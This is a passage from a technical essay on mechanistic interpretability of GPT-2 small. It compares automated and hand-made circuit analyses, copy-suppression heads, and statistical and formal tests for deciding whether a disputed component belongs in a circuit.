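| ACDC, KL divergence, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The two smallest circuits are very similar, which Conmy and colleagues count as a success for the search. But in both, some wrong argument scores well above the right one on average, so neither explains how the model does the task. When two analyses agree on a set of heads, those heads may be the easiest to find, and the model may still need others.

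The 98-edge circuit does better than the hand-made set of eight heads on both measures, with 79% fewer edges. The search had an advantage because it used one of these measures to choose its edges. Its result also depended on the type of knockout. At the same threshold, but with zeros in place of corrupted activations, the search returned a circuit of 177 edges with a KL divergence of 3.35 and a logit difference of −2.90.

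Disputes about single edges are harder to settle here because Heimersheim and Janiak never tested their proposed edges. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed the edges from the written description, and they give the total as 37 in one place in their paper and 39 in another. *Docstring official*, the documentation for a separate reimplementation, notes that the original left some token positions unspecified, so the software includes every position in the relevant part of the prompt.

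### One head with two functions

Both analyses include head 1.4, but only Heimersheim and Janiak's hand analysis found that it does two things. They patched each head at each token position separately and found that head 1.4 attends to the preceding tokens in the function's list of arguments and performs induction in the docstring.

They checked this with short prompts made of a start token, a special token, three random words and the special token again. At the second special token, an induction head should attend to the first of the three words, and a previous-token head should attend to the last. When the special token was "param", head 1.4 showed the induction pattern. When it was a comma, the head attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With most ordinary words as the special token, the head attended to the start token, which suggests that it was inactive.

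In follow-up work, researchers sorted about 5 million rows of this head's attention patterns, from 5,000 training prompts, and identified many more behaviours. So even "two functions" describes the head only on the docstring prompts.

ACDC's graph represented head 1.4 as a single node for all positions. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that no version of the graph they tried on this task could have separated the head's functions at different positions. Later versions of edge attribution patching distinguish positions, so a search using one of them could separate these functions.

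Heads 0.0 and 2.2 remained unexplained. When Heimersheim and Janiak removed both from the full model, its accuracy rose from 56% to 72%. They compared head 2.2 to the negative heads of the IOI circuit and left further study of it for future work. Conmy and colleagues list docstring and IOI as tasks where searches miss components that harm performance.

### The negative heads

Researchers later studied one of the IOI circuit's negative heads in much more detail. Wang and colleagues had found by hand that these heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the correct name's score. ACDC usually omits them because a search that favors a high logit difference discards components that lower it. Their effect was never seriously doubted, but it was unclear why a trained model would contain such heads, and whether they were part of its method for this task or had some other function that happened to interfere with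 it.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked for the answer outside the IOI task. They studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and proposed that its main function is *copy suppression*:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
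3. It lowers the score of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

This explains why head 10.7 lowers the right answer's score on IOI. The right answer there is always a name from earlier in the sentence, and the Name Movers predict it by copying. In ordinary text, copying is wrong often enough that suppressing it improves the model's predictions overall.

McDougall and colleagues first checked whether the proposed steps occur in practice. They replaced the head's output with its average and took a sample from the 5% of predictions where this had the largest effect. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were visible, meaning that a word from the text was among the ten strongest predictions at the head's input, was one of the two words the head attended to most, and was among the ten words whose scores the head lowered most. These large effects account for half of the head's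 benefit to the model, so the sample is weaker evidence about the other half.

### Reading the mechanism from the weights

The weights give separate evidence, because one can examine them without choosing any prompts. Let W_E turn tokens into vectors, let W_U be the final matrix that turns vectors into scores, and let W_OV be the product of the head's output and value matrices. McDougall and colleagues represented each token by the output of the first MLP layer for it, and computed

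W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E).

The result is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The column for "love" shows how much the head would add to each token's score if it attended only to "love". If the head suppresses copying, the entry for "love" itself should be among the lowest in that column. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own entry was one of the ten lowest, out of about 50,000. In the cases where the head attended strongly to a token in OpenWebText, that token was among the ten it suppressed most 78.24% of the time. The weights were therefore a good guide to what the head does with real text.

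A similar table, W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E), describes where the head attends. W_QK combines the query and key matrices. The row for "love" contains the attention score each earlier token would get if the model were predicting "love". In 95.72% of rows, the highest score went to the predicted token itself.

A head that only attended to earlier copies of the current word might produce a similar table, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for W_E and W_U. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the current word in place of the predicted one. The match was much weaker, which supports the claim that the head responds to predictions. They acknowledge that the calculation is idealised, since a real query contains more than one predicted word.

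### Keeping only the proposed mechanism

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything head 10.7 does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained. A head's output is a sum of contributions, one from each token it attends to, and they restricted this sum in two ways.

- They kept contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages.
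- From each remaining contribution, they kept only the part that directly lowers the score of the token it came from.

They compared the resulting predictions with the original ones and computed

effect explained = 1 − D_restricted / D_removed.

D_restricted is the average KL divergence when the head has only the restricted output, and D_removed is the average when its direct effect on the logits is replaced with a mean. For example, values of 0.023 and 0.100 would mean that copy suppression explains 77% of the effect. The measured share was 76.9%, and it rose to 88.1% for the 1% of predictions where removing the head made the most difference.

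The first restriction alone preserved 95.2% of the head's direct effect, and the second alone preserved 81.1%. Most of what the account misses is therefore in what the head writes, since nearly a fifth of its direct effect comes from something other than lowering the scores of the words it attends to.

The first restriction is also fairly lenient, because it filters the tokens that the head already attends to and doesn't predict how strongly the head will attend to each. A stricter version, which rebuilt the query from the vectors of predicted words, preserved less of the effect. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain exactly when copy suppression happens or how strong it will be. Even so, these experiments are much better evidence for the head's role than a result on IOI prompts alone, because they cover ordinary text and measure how much of the head's effect remains unexplained.

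### Why removing the Name Movers does so little

Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair in the IOI circuit. Knocking out the Name Movers stops them from predicting the right name, so the negative heads suppress that name less, which offsets some of the loss.

McDougall and colleagues measured the size of this effect by recording each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the knockout (x) and after it (y). A head's share of the repair is its change, y − x, divided by the sum of the changes for all later heads. For example, if a negative head's contribution goes from −2.0 to −0.5 and the changes add up to 5.0, its share is 1.5 / 5.0, or 30%. The measured share for heads 10.7 and 11.10 together was 39%.

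Unlike the negative heads, the Backup Name Movers attend less to a name when the Name Movers copy it, so they copy it more once the Name Movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues tested whether both kinds of head respond to the part of the Name Movers' output that directly raises the right name's score. Removing this part made little difference to most of the backup heads, so these must respond to something else in that output. The same part explained only some of the negative heads' response.

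The two negative heads also affect each other. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a word, the model predicts it less strongly, so head 11.10 suppresses it less. Removing head 10.7 makes head 11.10 suppress more, so knocking out either head alone understates its contribution. Most of head 10.7's effect on the loss is direct, and the path through head 11.10 accounts for up to half of the rest.

### What changed for heads 10.7 and 11.10

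The follow-up supports the hand analysis's finding that head 10.7 matters, but revises its account of what the head does. A circuit meant to reproduce the model's confidence in "Mary" must include the head, but one limited to the parts that produce "Mary" can omit it, as long as the description mentions that a general mechanism partly counteracts those parts.

Evidence from other tasks and models supports the same conclusion. On repeated sequences of random tokens, head 10.7 lowered the score of the correct next token more than any other head in GPT-2 small. When McDougall and colleagues applied the attention test to every head in GPT-2 medium, the two that stood out most were among that model's three most negative heads on IOI. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism in either GPT-2 medium or Pythia.

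McDougall and colleagues studied head 11.10 much less than head 10.7, and the 76.9% figure applies only to 10.7. The researchers don't settle why these negative heads form. The heads may correct overconfidence, since removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They may also correct crude copying by earlier layers. Both explanations could be true, and McDougall and colleagues suggest examining checkpoints saved during training to see whether negative heads appear at the same time as copying. The follow-up was not fully independent, because Arthur Conmy co-wrote it as well as the IOI and ACDC papers.

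### The gendered-pronoun circuit

At a 2023 hackathon, Chris Mathwin and colleagues applied ACDC to gendered pronouns, for which no hand-made circuit existed at the time. ACDC proposed the disputed component, which a human analyst would probably not have expected.

The task is to complete sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The corrupted prompts began with "That person" in place of "So Dave". Unlike the docstring search, this one gave the important token positions their own nodes. Conmy and colleagues describe the main route in the resulting graph, which they obtained with 100 examples and a threshold of 0.05:

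1. At the name, head 0.4 and the first MLP layer process the name's vector.
2. Heads 4.3 and 6.0 move the result from the name to the word "is".
3. MLP layer 7 processes it at "is", and heads 9.7 and 10.9 use it to produce the pronoun.

Surprisingly, the path passes through "is", a word that carries no information about gender. MLP layer 7 at this position had more incoming edges than any other component in the graph. Conmy and colleagues point out that a saliency map, which scores how much each input word influences the output, could not have revealed this.

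ACDC tests edges in a model that it has already partly corrupted, so the route through "is" might have mattered only in that corrupted model. Mathwin and colleagues therefore examined the attention patterns in normal runs. Heads 4.3 and 6.0 did attend to the name, and heads 9.7 and 10.9 attended to "is". Path patching on the intermediate components gave further evidence that the route matters.

The checks don't settle whether the whole circuit handles gender. Changing "So Dave" to "That person" removes the name along with its gender, so some of the circuit may detect that a name is present or that a pronoun should come next. Neel Nanda, commenting on the project, suggested using a name of the opposite gender instead, which would isolate the choice between "he" and "she". The circuit's small size is also less impressive than it looks. One version achieved 65% of the model's performance with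 5% of the possible pairs of head and token position, but Nanda suspected that most positions were irrelevant to the task.

Later evidence from a different task makes the stop at "is" more plausible. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) studied how GPT-2 small judges whether a film review is positive. Some of the important heads attended to the word "movie" as well as to the adjective and verb that express the opinion. Path patching showed that heads 7.1 and 7.5 write information about the opinion onto "movie", where heads 8.5 and 9.2 read it. (ACDC also returned head 9.2 for IOI at a low threshold.) Patching these routes changed the logit difference by 7% for head 7.1 and 4% for head 7.5. Patching at other positions had no comparable effect.

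These effects are small, and the second would have missed the 5% cut-off the researchers used to select the main heads. But in both tasks, despite the different prompts and heads, the model gathers information at an intermediate word before using it. Conmy and colleagues now describe the pronoun circuit as an early example of this pattern, called *summarisation*.

### New evidence on the IOI circuit

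Work since 2024 has reopened some of the IOI circuit's omissions, mainly by tracing what the heads respond to. Franco (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, splits the matrix that produces a head's attention scores into simple terms:

score = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x)(v_k · y).

Here x and y are the residual streams at the two positions, u_k and v_k are fixed directions, and σ_k is the weight of each term. Franco found that a few terms often carry the signals between heads. One can then look for the earlier components that wrote in those directions. When he traced the IOI circuit, he found details and redundant paths that earlier studies had not reported.

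*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives an example that affects the hand-made list. On a prompt where the right answer is "Justin", five of GPT-2 small's MLP layers (0, 1, 2, 7 and 8) and head 0.8 mark "Justin" as a proper noun. The last word of the prompt, "to", carries a matching signal, and the match makes Name Movers 9.9 and 10.0 attend more to "Justin".

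Head 0.8 is not among the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Their search did not cover the MLP layers, but a separate knockout check showed that the first one matters a lot. Their corrupted prompts probably also hid this contribution, because replacing "Mary" with "Alice" leaves a proper noun in the same place. The marking stays the same, so patching it should change little. The trace is therefore a good reason to include these components in a circuit that explains how the Name Movers find names, but not in one that explains only how they choose between two names. Patching head 0.8 with a corrupted prompt that has a common noun in place of "Justin" would test this directly.

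The same paper shows why a head's place in the circuit can depend on the template. In a Pythia model, head 4.5 responds to the repeated name on two templates. On one of them, it also responds to a repeated "to", and that signal passes through head 6.5 before reaching the later heads. Someone who studied only the other template could correctly leave this route out of the circuit.

Sparse autoencoders have been less useful for settling disputes about the later heads. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few features out of a large set. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* replaced the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers with these reconstructions on the IOI task, and compared the damage with the damage from mean ablation. The reconstructions seemed good enough for the layers that contain the Previous Token and Induction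 Heads, but not for the first layer or the layers with the S-Inhibition Heads, Name Movers and negative heads, so the researchers could not build a complete circuit out of features. They suspected that the features for copy suppression were missing, but did not investigate. A negative head's absence from a circuit built with these autoencoders would therefore be weak evidence that the head plays no part in the task.

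## Controls: models with known circuits, and comparison with chance

Every experiment described so far produces a number for a disputed component, such as a change in logit difference, and the experimenter has to decide whether that number is large. A control helps with this because it is the same experiment run where the answer is already known, either because a component certainly matters or because there is nothing to find.

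Controls are most important when a search has selected from many edges. ACDC's fine-grained run on the IOI task kept 443 of 32,923 edges, including some that touched the disputed heads 9.2 and 11.11. Nobody knows how often an idle edge would reach that run's threshold by chance. If it happened only 1% of the time, the search would keep about 330 idle edges, three quarters of the 443 it kept.

### Compiled models

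Tracr compiles programs into transformer weights, so the programmer knows which parts of the model do what. The programs are written in RASP, a simple language for operations that a transformer can perform. Conmy and colleagues tested their searches on two models compiled with Tracr. The one that calculates proportions has a circuit of 10 edges, and the one that reverses lists has a circuit of 15.

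When the searches replaced removed parts with zeros, ACDC ordered the edges perfectly in both models (an area under the curve of 1.00), while Subnetwork Probing scored 0.83 and 0.80. When they used corrupted activations instead of zeros, ACDC scored 0.68 on the first model and 0.20 on the second. A random ordering would score about 0.5.

By rescoring, Miller and colleagues traced these low scores to an answer key that didn't suit resampling. A compiled model is therefore a valid control only if its answer key suits the knockout the experimenter uses on the disputed component.

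Compiled models also differ greatly from trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in compiled models are zero, and that these models use only a small part of their activations for the task. Trained networks are also thought to store many features in overlapping directions, which Tracr models don't do. Unused parts of a Tracr model are normally close to zero, so zero ablation probably works better there than in GPT-2 small.

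### Training a model to have a chosen circuit

Gupta and colleagues tried to combine a known circuit with realistic weights. They started with a simple graph, usually a Tracr model, and assigned each of its parts to a part of a new transformer. They then trained the transformer to meet three conditions:

- On an ordinary run, it gives the right output.
- If a part of the graph and the assigned part of the transformer both take their values from another input, the two outputs agree.
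- If an unassigned part of the transformer takes its activation from another input, the output stays correct.

An earlier training method lacked the last condition, and in the resulting models, components outside the intended circuit affected the output. For example, suppose component A is meant to compute 3x + 2. After training, A outputs 3x + 2, B outputs x, C outputs −x, and the model adds up all three. Every swap of A's activation gives the expected result because B and C cancel. But if we replace only B's activation with the one from an input where x is larger by 3, the output rises by 3, so B affects the output even though it isn't part of the intended circuit.

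The benchmark contains 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. The other has six layers of four heads and performs a simplified version of the IOI task. Its three-step circuit detects the repeated name, passes this information on, and raises the scores of the other names.

To test how realistic the models were, the researchers ran ACDC on compiled, benchmark and normally trained versions of 11 tasks. They replaced whatever ACDC rejected with averages and measured the remaining accuracy at various thresholds. The benchmark models' accuracy tracked that of the normally trained models more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did. In the example they plot, the benchmark model's weights were also distributed much like those of a normally trained model.

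The models are very small, and each performs only one task. Which components appear to matter also depends on the type of knockout. Components outside the circuit had no effect when the researchers replaced their activations with averages, but some had an effect when the replacements were zeros. Training penalised only changes caused by swapping activations, so a component outside the circuit could still contribute a constant. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may therefore not be entirely correct.

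Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on 16 of the models. ACDC recovered the circuits better than the version of Subnetwork Probing that selects whole components, and a difference that large would occur about 4 times in 10,000 if the methods were equally good. Earlier comparisons on hand-made circuits had not shown a clear difference between the two. ACDC did not differ significantly from EAP-IG. They take this to mean that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but 16 models are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

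Plain edge attribution patching did badly, possibly because gradients in these models are very small after training to perfect scores. This weakens the researchers' claim that a method that fails on such simple models will also fail on large ones, since a failure here could be a side effect of the training.

Such a benchmark is mainly useful for measuring the error rates of the test planned for a disputed component. An experimenter can run the test on models with known circuits, using the same knockout and metric, and count how often it flags idle heads and misses working ones. The simplified IOI circuit has no backup or negative heads, so it can't be used to measure how well the test handles them. GPT-2 small itself provides a rougher check. If a test cannot detect Name Mover 9.9, its failure to detect head 9.2 is only weak evidence that 9.2 plays no role.

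### Scrambled networks and the dead salmon

Researchers can measure how often a method finds a circuit that doesn't exist by running it on a network that can't do the task. Conmy and colleagues made such networks from trained ones by permuting the query, key and value matrices of each layer along the head dimension, and the bias terms of any MLP layers. This destroys the learned behaviour but preserves properties such as the average size of the activations.

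The searches then tried to reproduce the trained network's outputs on an induction task. Subnetwork Probing made some progress when it replaced activations with zeros, and a little when it replaced them with corrupted activations. The other older method, which ranks heads by their gradients, also made progress with zeros. The paper reports no such progress for ACDC, but that result doesn't give an error rate for a single edge in GPT-2 small.

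*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more general statistical test based on random networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some where activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs.

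The proposed test applies the same interpretability method to the trained network and to B randomised ones, and gives each result a score, such as the faithfulness of the circuit found. The p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the trained network were no different from the randomised ones, is then

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

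If 3 of 100 randomised networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even 20 can give a result below the usual 0.05 threshold.

The paper applies this to *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did much better than chance at predicting whether a film review was positive. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. For predicting parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Probes on the random copies could do well because much of the information was already in the words themselves and survived a pass through random layers.

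These probing results don't carry over directly to circuit searches, because a probe shows only that information is present, while a circuit search changes activations and measures the effect. On circuits, the paper cites Méloux and colleagues (2025), who searched toy models exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks.

Beating a fully random network is easy, as the paper acknowledges, because a trained model usually does the task far better whether or not the disputed head contributes. The paper also suggests randomising just one block of the network, and an experimenter could do the same with one head. For head 9.2, the experimenter would give it new random weights of similar size 100 times and measure the effect of knocking it out each time. If the trained head has a larger effect than almost all the random versions, what it learned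 probably matters. A smaller effect would be harder to interpret, because a head with random weights can badly disrupt the model.

### Published circuits under formal tests

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for circuits and applied them to six circuits that researchers often use to evaluate circuit-search methods. Each test rejects its null hypothesis, a default claim, only if the data would be very unlikely were that claim true.

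| Test | Null hypothesis | If the test rejects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence | On a random prompt, the circuit outperforms the full model between 40% and 60% of the time | The circuit and the model perform differently |
| Independence | With the circuit knocked out, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Something outside the circuit carries information about the task |
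| Minimality | The edge has a larger effect than over 90% of randomly added edges | The edge is unnecessary |

In all three tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the test fails to reject that hypothesis. A circuit can therefore pass because it is good or because there was too little data to reveal a problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real problems.

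| Circuit | Prompts on which it outperforms the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Tracr circuits | None (identical scores) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The docstring result is unclear because the paper's main text says the circuit passes the minimality test, but an appendix says that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from random ones.

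The equivalence test counts only how often the circuit outperforms the model, so a circuit that is always slightly worse would fail, while one that is much better on half the prompts and much worse on the other half would pass.

To test independence, the researchers measured how strongly the two sets of scores were related, then repeatedly shuffled one set and measured again for comparison. The IOI circuit failed with a p-value of 0.01, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that their circuit is incomplete. The induction circuit passed with a p-value of 0.67, but its data set had only 40 text sequences, so the test might have missed a weak relationship.

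Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, with little effect on how closely either circuit matched the model. The IOI result is unsurprising because they used the ACDC paper's version of the circuit, which includes many edges that nobody had tested individually.

The IOI circuit did much better in a less demanding test against random subgraphs, which the researchers built by adding random paths from input to output. It was significantly more faithful than random subgraphs containing 90% of the model's edges. The circuit is therefore far from a random collection of parts, but about a fifth of its edges may still be unnecessary, so beating chance as a whole is little evidence that any single edge belongs in it.

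When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with corrupted ones, knocking out the whole model hurt performance on the IOI and greater-than tasks less than knocking out the circuit alone. This didn't happen when they replaced activations with zeros. They conclude that the size of a knockout's effect isn't enough to judge a circuit, especially when the knockout uses corrupted activations.

### A test for one disputed edge

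The minimality test can be adapted to a single disputed edge:

1. Choose the circuit, prompts, knockout and score in advance. If the circuit lacks the disputed edge, add it along with any connections it needs to reach the input and output.
2. Remove the edge, record the absolute change in the score on each prompt, and take the average.
3. Put the edge back and add a random path from input to output that contains at least one new edge. Remove one of the new edges and record the average change in the same way.
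4. Repeat step 3 many times. Shi and colleagues used 10,000 random edges for the IOI and greater-than circuits and 1,000 for the others.
5. Count the random edges that had a smaller effect than the disputed one.

Because the test uses absolute changes, edges that lower the right answer's score count as much as those that raise it.

The first null hypothesis is that the disputed edge matters, meaning that it has a larger effect than at least 90% of random edges. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the edge would beat 80 or fewer of 100 random edges only 0.2% of the time, so a result of 80 rejects this hypothesis. A result of 97 doesn't reject it, but that alone is not evidence that the edge matters. To show that it matters, the experimenter needs to reject the opposite null hypothesis, that the edge beats at most 90% of random edges. Under that hypothesis, it would beat 97 or more at most 0.8%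 of the time, so a result of 97 rejects it. Any result from 85 to 95 rejects neither hypothesis at the 5% level.

The 90% cut-off is lenient. If a disputed edge beats 9,200 of 10,000 random edges, it almost certainly meets the cut-off, yet 800 supposedly idle edges did at least as well. The formula from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is stricter, and it applies just as well to random edges as to random networks. It gives 801/10,001, or 0.08, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. For the edge that beat 97 of 100, it gives 4/101, or 0.04. The formula suits a disputed edge better because the question is whether an idle edge could easily have had the same effect.

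When testing several edges, Shi and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. If an experimenter tests all 28 paths from head 9.2 to the final residual stream and to the agreed circuit's heads in later layers, each p-value must be at most 0.05/28, or 0.0018. With the stricter formula, the experimenter would need at least 559 random edges, none of which could have an effect as large as the disputed edge's. Testing all 32,923 edges in ACDC's graph would require about 658,000 random edges.

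The correction for multiple tests should also account for how the edge was found. If a search picked the edge because its effect was among the largest of thousands, it will rank high among random edges even if all of them are idle. Retesting on fresh prompts removes the part of the effect that came from chance features of the first set. It doesn't help if idle edges have small effects that persist across prompts, because the search will have selected the largest of these. In that case, the correction should count every edge the search considered.

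The test also assumes that randomly added edges have no effect. If the circuit is missing important parts, as the IOI circuit is, some random paths may restore them. The random edges then have larger effects, and a genuine edge may not stand out from them. The docstring circuit had the opposite problem. Its random edges had almost no effect, so even an edge with a very small effect could pass the test. Shi and colleagues could still remove a few edges without harming the circuit.

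Their results don't settle the dispute about head 9.2, because they tested the hand-made IOI circuit, which doesn't contain that head. If an edge from head 9.2 passed the stricter test, we would know that its effect on these prompts was larger than expected from an idle edge, but not what the head does.

### Including, excluding or abstaining

A disputed component can also enter or leave a circuit when a few prompts change. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits that EAP-IG found. The method in *Certified Circuits* runs a search on many random subsets of the prompts and counts how often the search selects each component.

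The experimenter chooses a threshold τ of at least 0.5. The method includes a component if the search selects it in more than a fraction τ of the subsets, excludes it if the search leaves it out in more than a fraction τ, and otherwise abstains. With τ at 0.95, the method includes a component selected in 98% of subsets, excludes one selected in 2%, and abstains on one selected in 60%.

The method also guarantees that a decision is stable if someone adds, deletes or replaces up to r prompts, where

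r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

and p_del is the probability of leaving any given prompt out of a subset. The formula has a simple explanation. Suppose someone replaces r prompts. A random subset leaves out all of them with probability p_del^r, and the search then returns the same circuit as before. The fraction of subsets that include a component can therefore fall by at most 1 − p_del^r. If it started above τ, it stays above one half as long as p_del^r is at least 1.5 − τ. (It could still fall below τ, so a new run on the edited prompts might abstain.) The method has to estimate these fractions from a limited number of subsets, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

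With τ at 0.95 and p_del at 0.9, r is 5 and each search uses only about a tenth of the prompts. ACDC's IOI runs had 50 prompts, which would leave about five per search. A larger set would make each search more reliable, but r would still be 5 because the formula doesn't depend on the number of prompts. Five changes in a set of 1,000 is only 0.5%, so the guarantee would not cover a new template or a paraphrase of every prompt.

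Anani and colleagues tested the method with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, using the greater-than task and two versions of the IOI task. The resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits and were at least as accurate. Many of the edges that EAP-IG normally selects are therefore unstable and unnecessary for accuracy on these tasks, though the model could still use some of them as redundant parts.

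A stable decision can also be consistently wrong. For example, an ACDC search that uses logit difference would probably leave out the Negative Name Movers on nearly every subset, and this mistake would pass the stability test. If the search consistently included head 9.2, that would rule out a few unusual prompts as the only reason for including it. It would not rule out a flaw in the search, and it would not show what the head does.

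### What a proof of minimality leaves open

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use mathematical proof instead of sampling. They combine a model and its circuit into one larger network, then use software for verifying neural networks to prove that the circuit's output differs from the model's by at most a set amount for every input in a continuous region. They can also prove that the circuit stays faithful when the activations outside it take any value that inputs in such a region can produce.

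They distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a toy model that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂. Its six components compute v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 otherwise. The model combines all six with ⊕. Since v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ is always 0, the output is x₂.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
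| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit shows why testing parts one at a time can mislead. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, so both look necessary, but the circuit still works when both are removed because v₁ already gives the right answer.

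A search that tries removing each component once, and leaves it out if the circuit stays faithful, is guaranteed only to pass through a quasi-minimal circuit. Repeating the search until no component can be removed produces a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components. For the 32,923 edges in ACDC's graph, that could mean about a billion checks, each requiring a proof. Hadad and colleagues ran their experiments on vision models that are standard in verification research, so their results don't show whether the method could handle even GPT-2 small. Text adds another difficulty because a continuous region around a prompt contains vectors that don't correspond to any text.

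Even a computationally feasible proof might not settle a dispute. In the toy model, the circuit of v₂ and v₄ is faithful and subset-minimal without v₁, although v₁ can do the whole task alone. Two analysts could each prove that their circuit is minimal, even though only one of the circuits contains v₁.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a related result for two components, A and B, that each copy an input bit X into an OR gate. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help us choose between the circuit with only A and the one with only B, because they are the same size and swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged. Testing more prompts or comparing with random networks wouldn't help either, since both circuits fit the model's normal behaviour perfectly.

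An intervention can distinguish these circuits. If the experimenter sets A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0 because it omits A. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both components predicts both results correctly.

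## How much evidence should settle a dispute

Two analysts can accept every measurement of a head and still disagree about whether it belongs in the circuit, because they apply different standards. One might require the head to be on the hand-made list of circuit heads. Another might require an effect larger than chance, evidence that the head acts through a specific path, a role that predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs, or several of these. The first standard would exclude head 9.2 because it is not on the hand-made list for the IOI task, but applying the others would require experiments.

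### The hand-made circuit as the answer key

Researchers still often score a circuit search by comparing its result with a hand-made circuit, although Conmy and colleagues warned in 2023 that such circuits are not fully reliable. In *S^3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) call the IOI circuit a "reliable reference". They report the percentage of the circuit's heads that each method recovers when it may return 50, 100, 150 or 200 parts.

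There is a good case for judging searches against the published circuit. Several kinds of experiment support its main heads, and nobody has a complete answer to use instead. A search that misses Name Mover 9.9 has probably gone wrong.

But the percentage recovered is not evidence about head 9.2, because including or excluding an unlisted head doesn't change it. A method can also raise its score by returning more parts. With a limit of 150 parts, a method could recover the whole IOI circuit by returning all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Zheng and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the parts their method had selected (76 on average). Accuracy on the task fell by 96%, while removing a similar number of random parts had no effect.

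Head 9.2 counts as a mistake under scores that also penalise extra parts, but Conmy and colleagues report no test of the undocumented heads they call "extraneous".

The answer key is also imperfect. On Conmy and colleagues' prompts, their version of the hand-made IOI circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model. A search that matched the circuit exactly would reproduce that shortfall. Building a key also takes judgement. For the greater-than circuit, Conmy and colleagues left out many edges from early layers, which would otherwise have made up more than half the total.

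A new circuit that appears to agree with the hand-made one can still raise new disputes. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) presents an IOI circuit built from sparse-autoencoder features and describes it as closely agreeing with the hand-made, head-level circuit by Wang and colleagues. Yet three of the ten heads it matches to these features (3.2, 4.1 and 7.6) are not in that circuit, although 4.1 may be a misprint for 4.11. The hand-made circuit is useful for checking that a method finds well-supported heads, but it can't settle whether an unlisted head belongs.

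### Effects, paths and roles

Testing whether a head's knockout effect is larger than chance does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the head, and the same test applies to hand-made and automated circuits. Head 9.2 would pass if removing it on fresh prompts changed the output more than removing suitable control heads did.

A statistically reliable effect can be too small to matter. Suppose that removing a head lowers the logit difference by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between prompts. With 50 prompts, the standard error is 0.028, so the effect can't be distinguished from zero. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.002 and the same effect is five standard errors from zero, but it is still only 0.3% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. The analysts therefore need to agree on a minimum effect size as well as a significance level.

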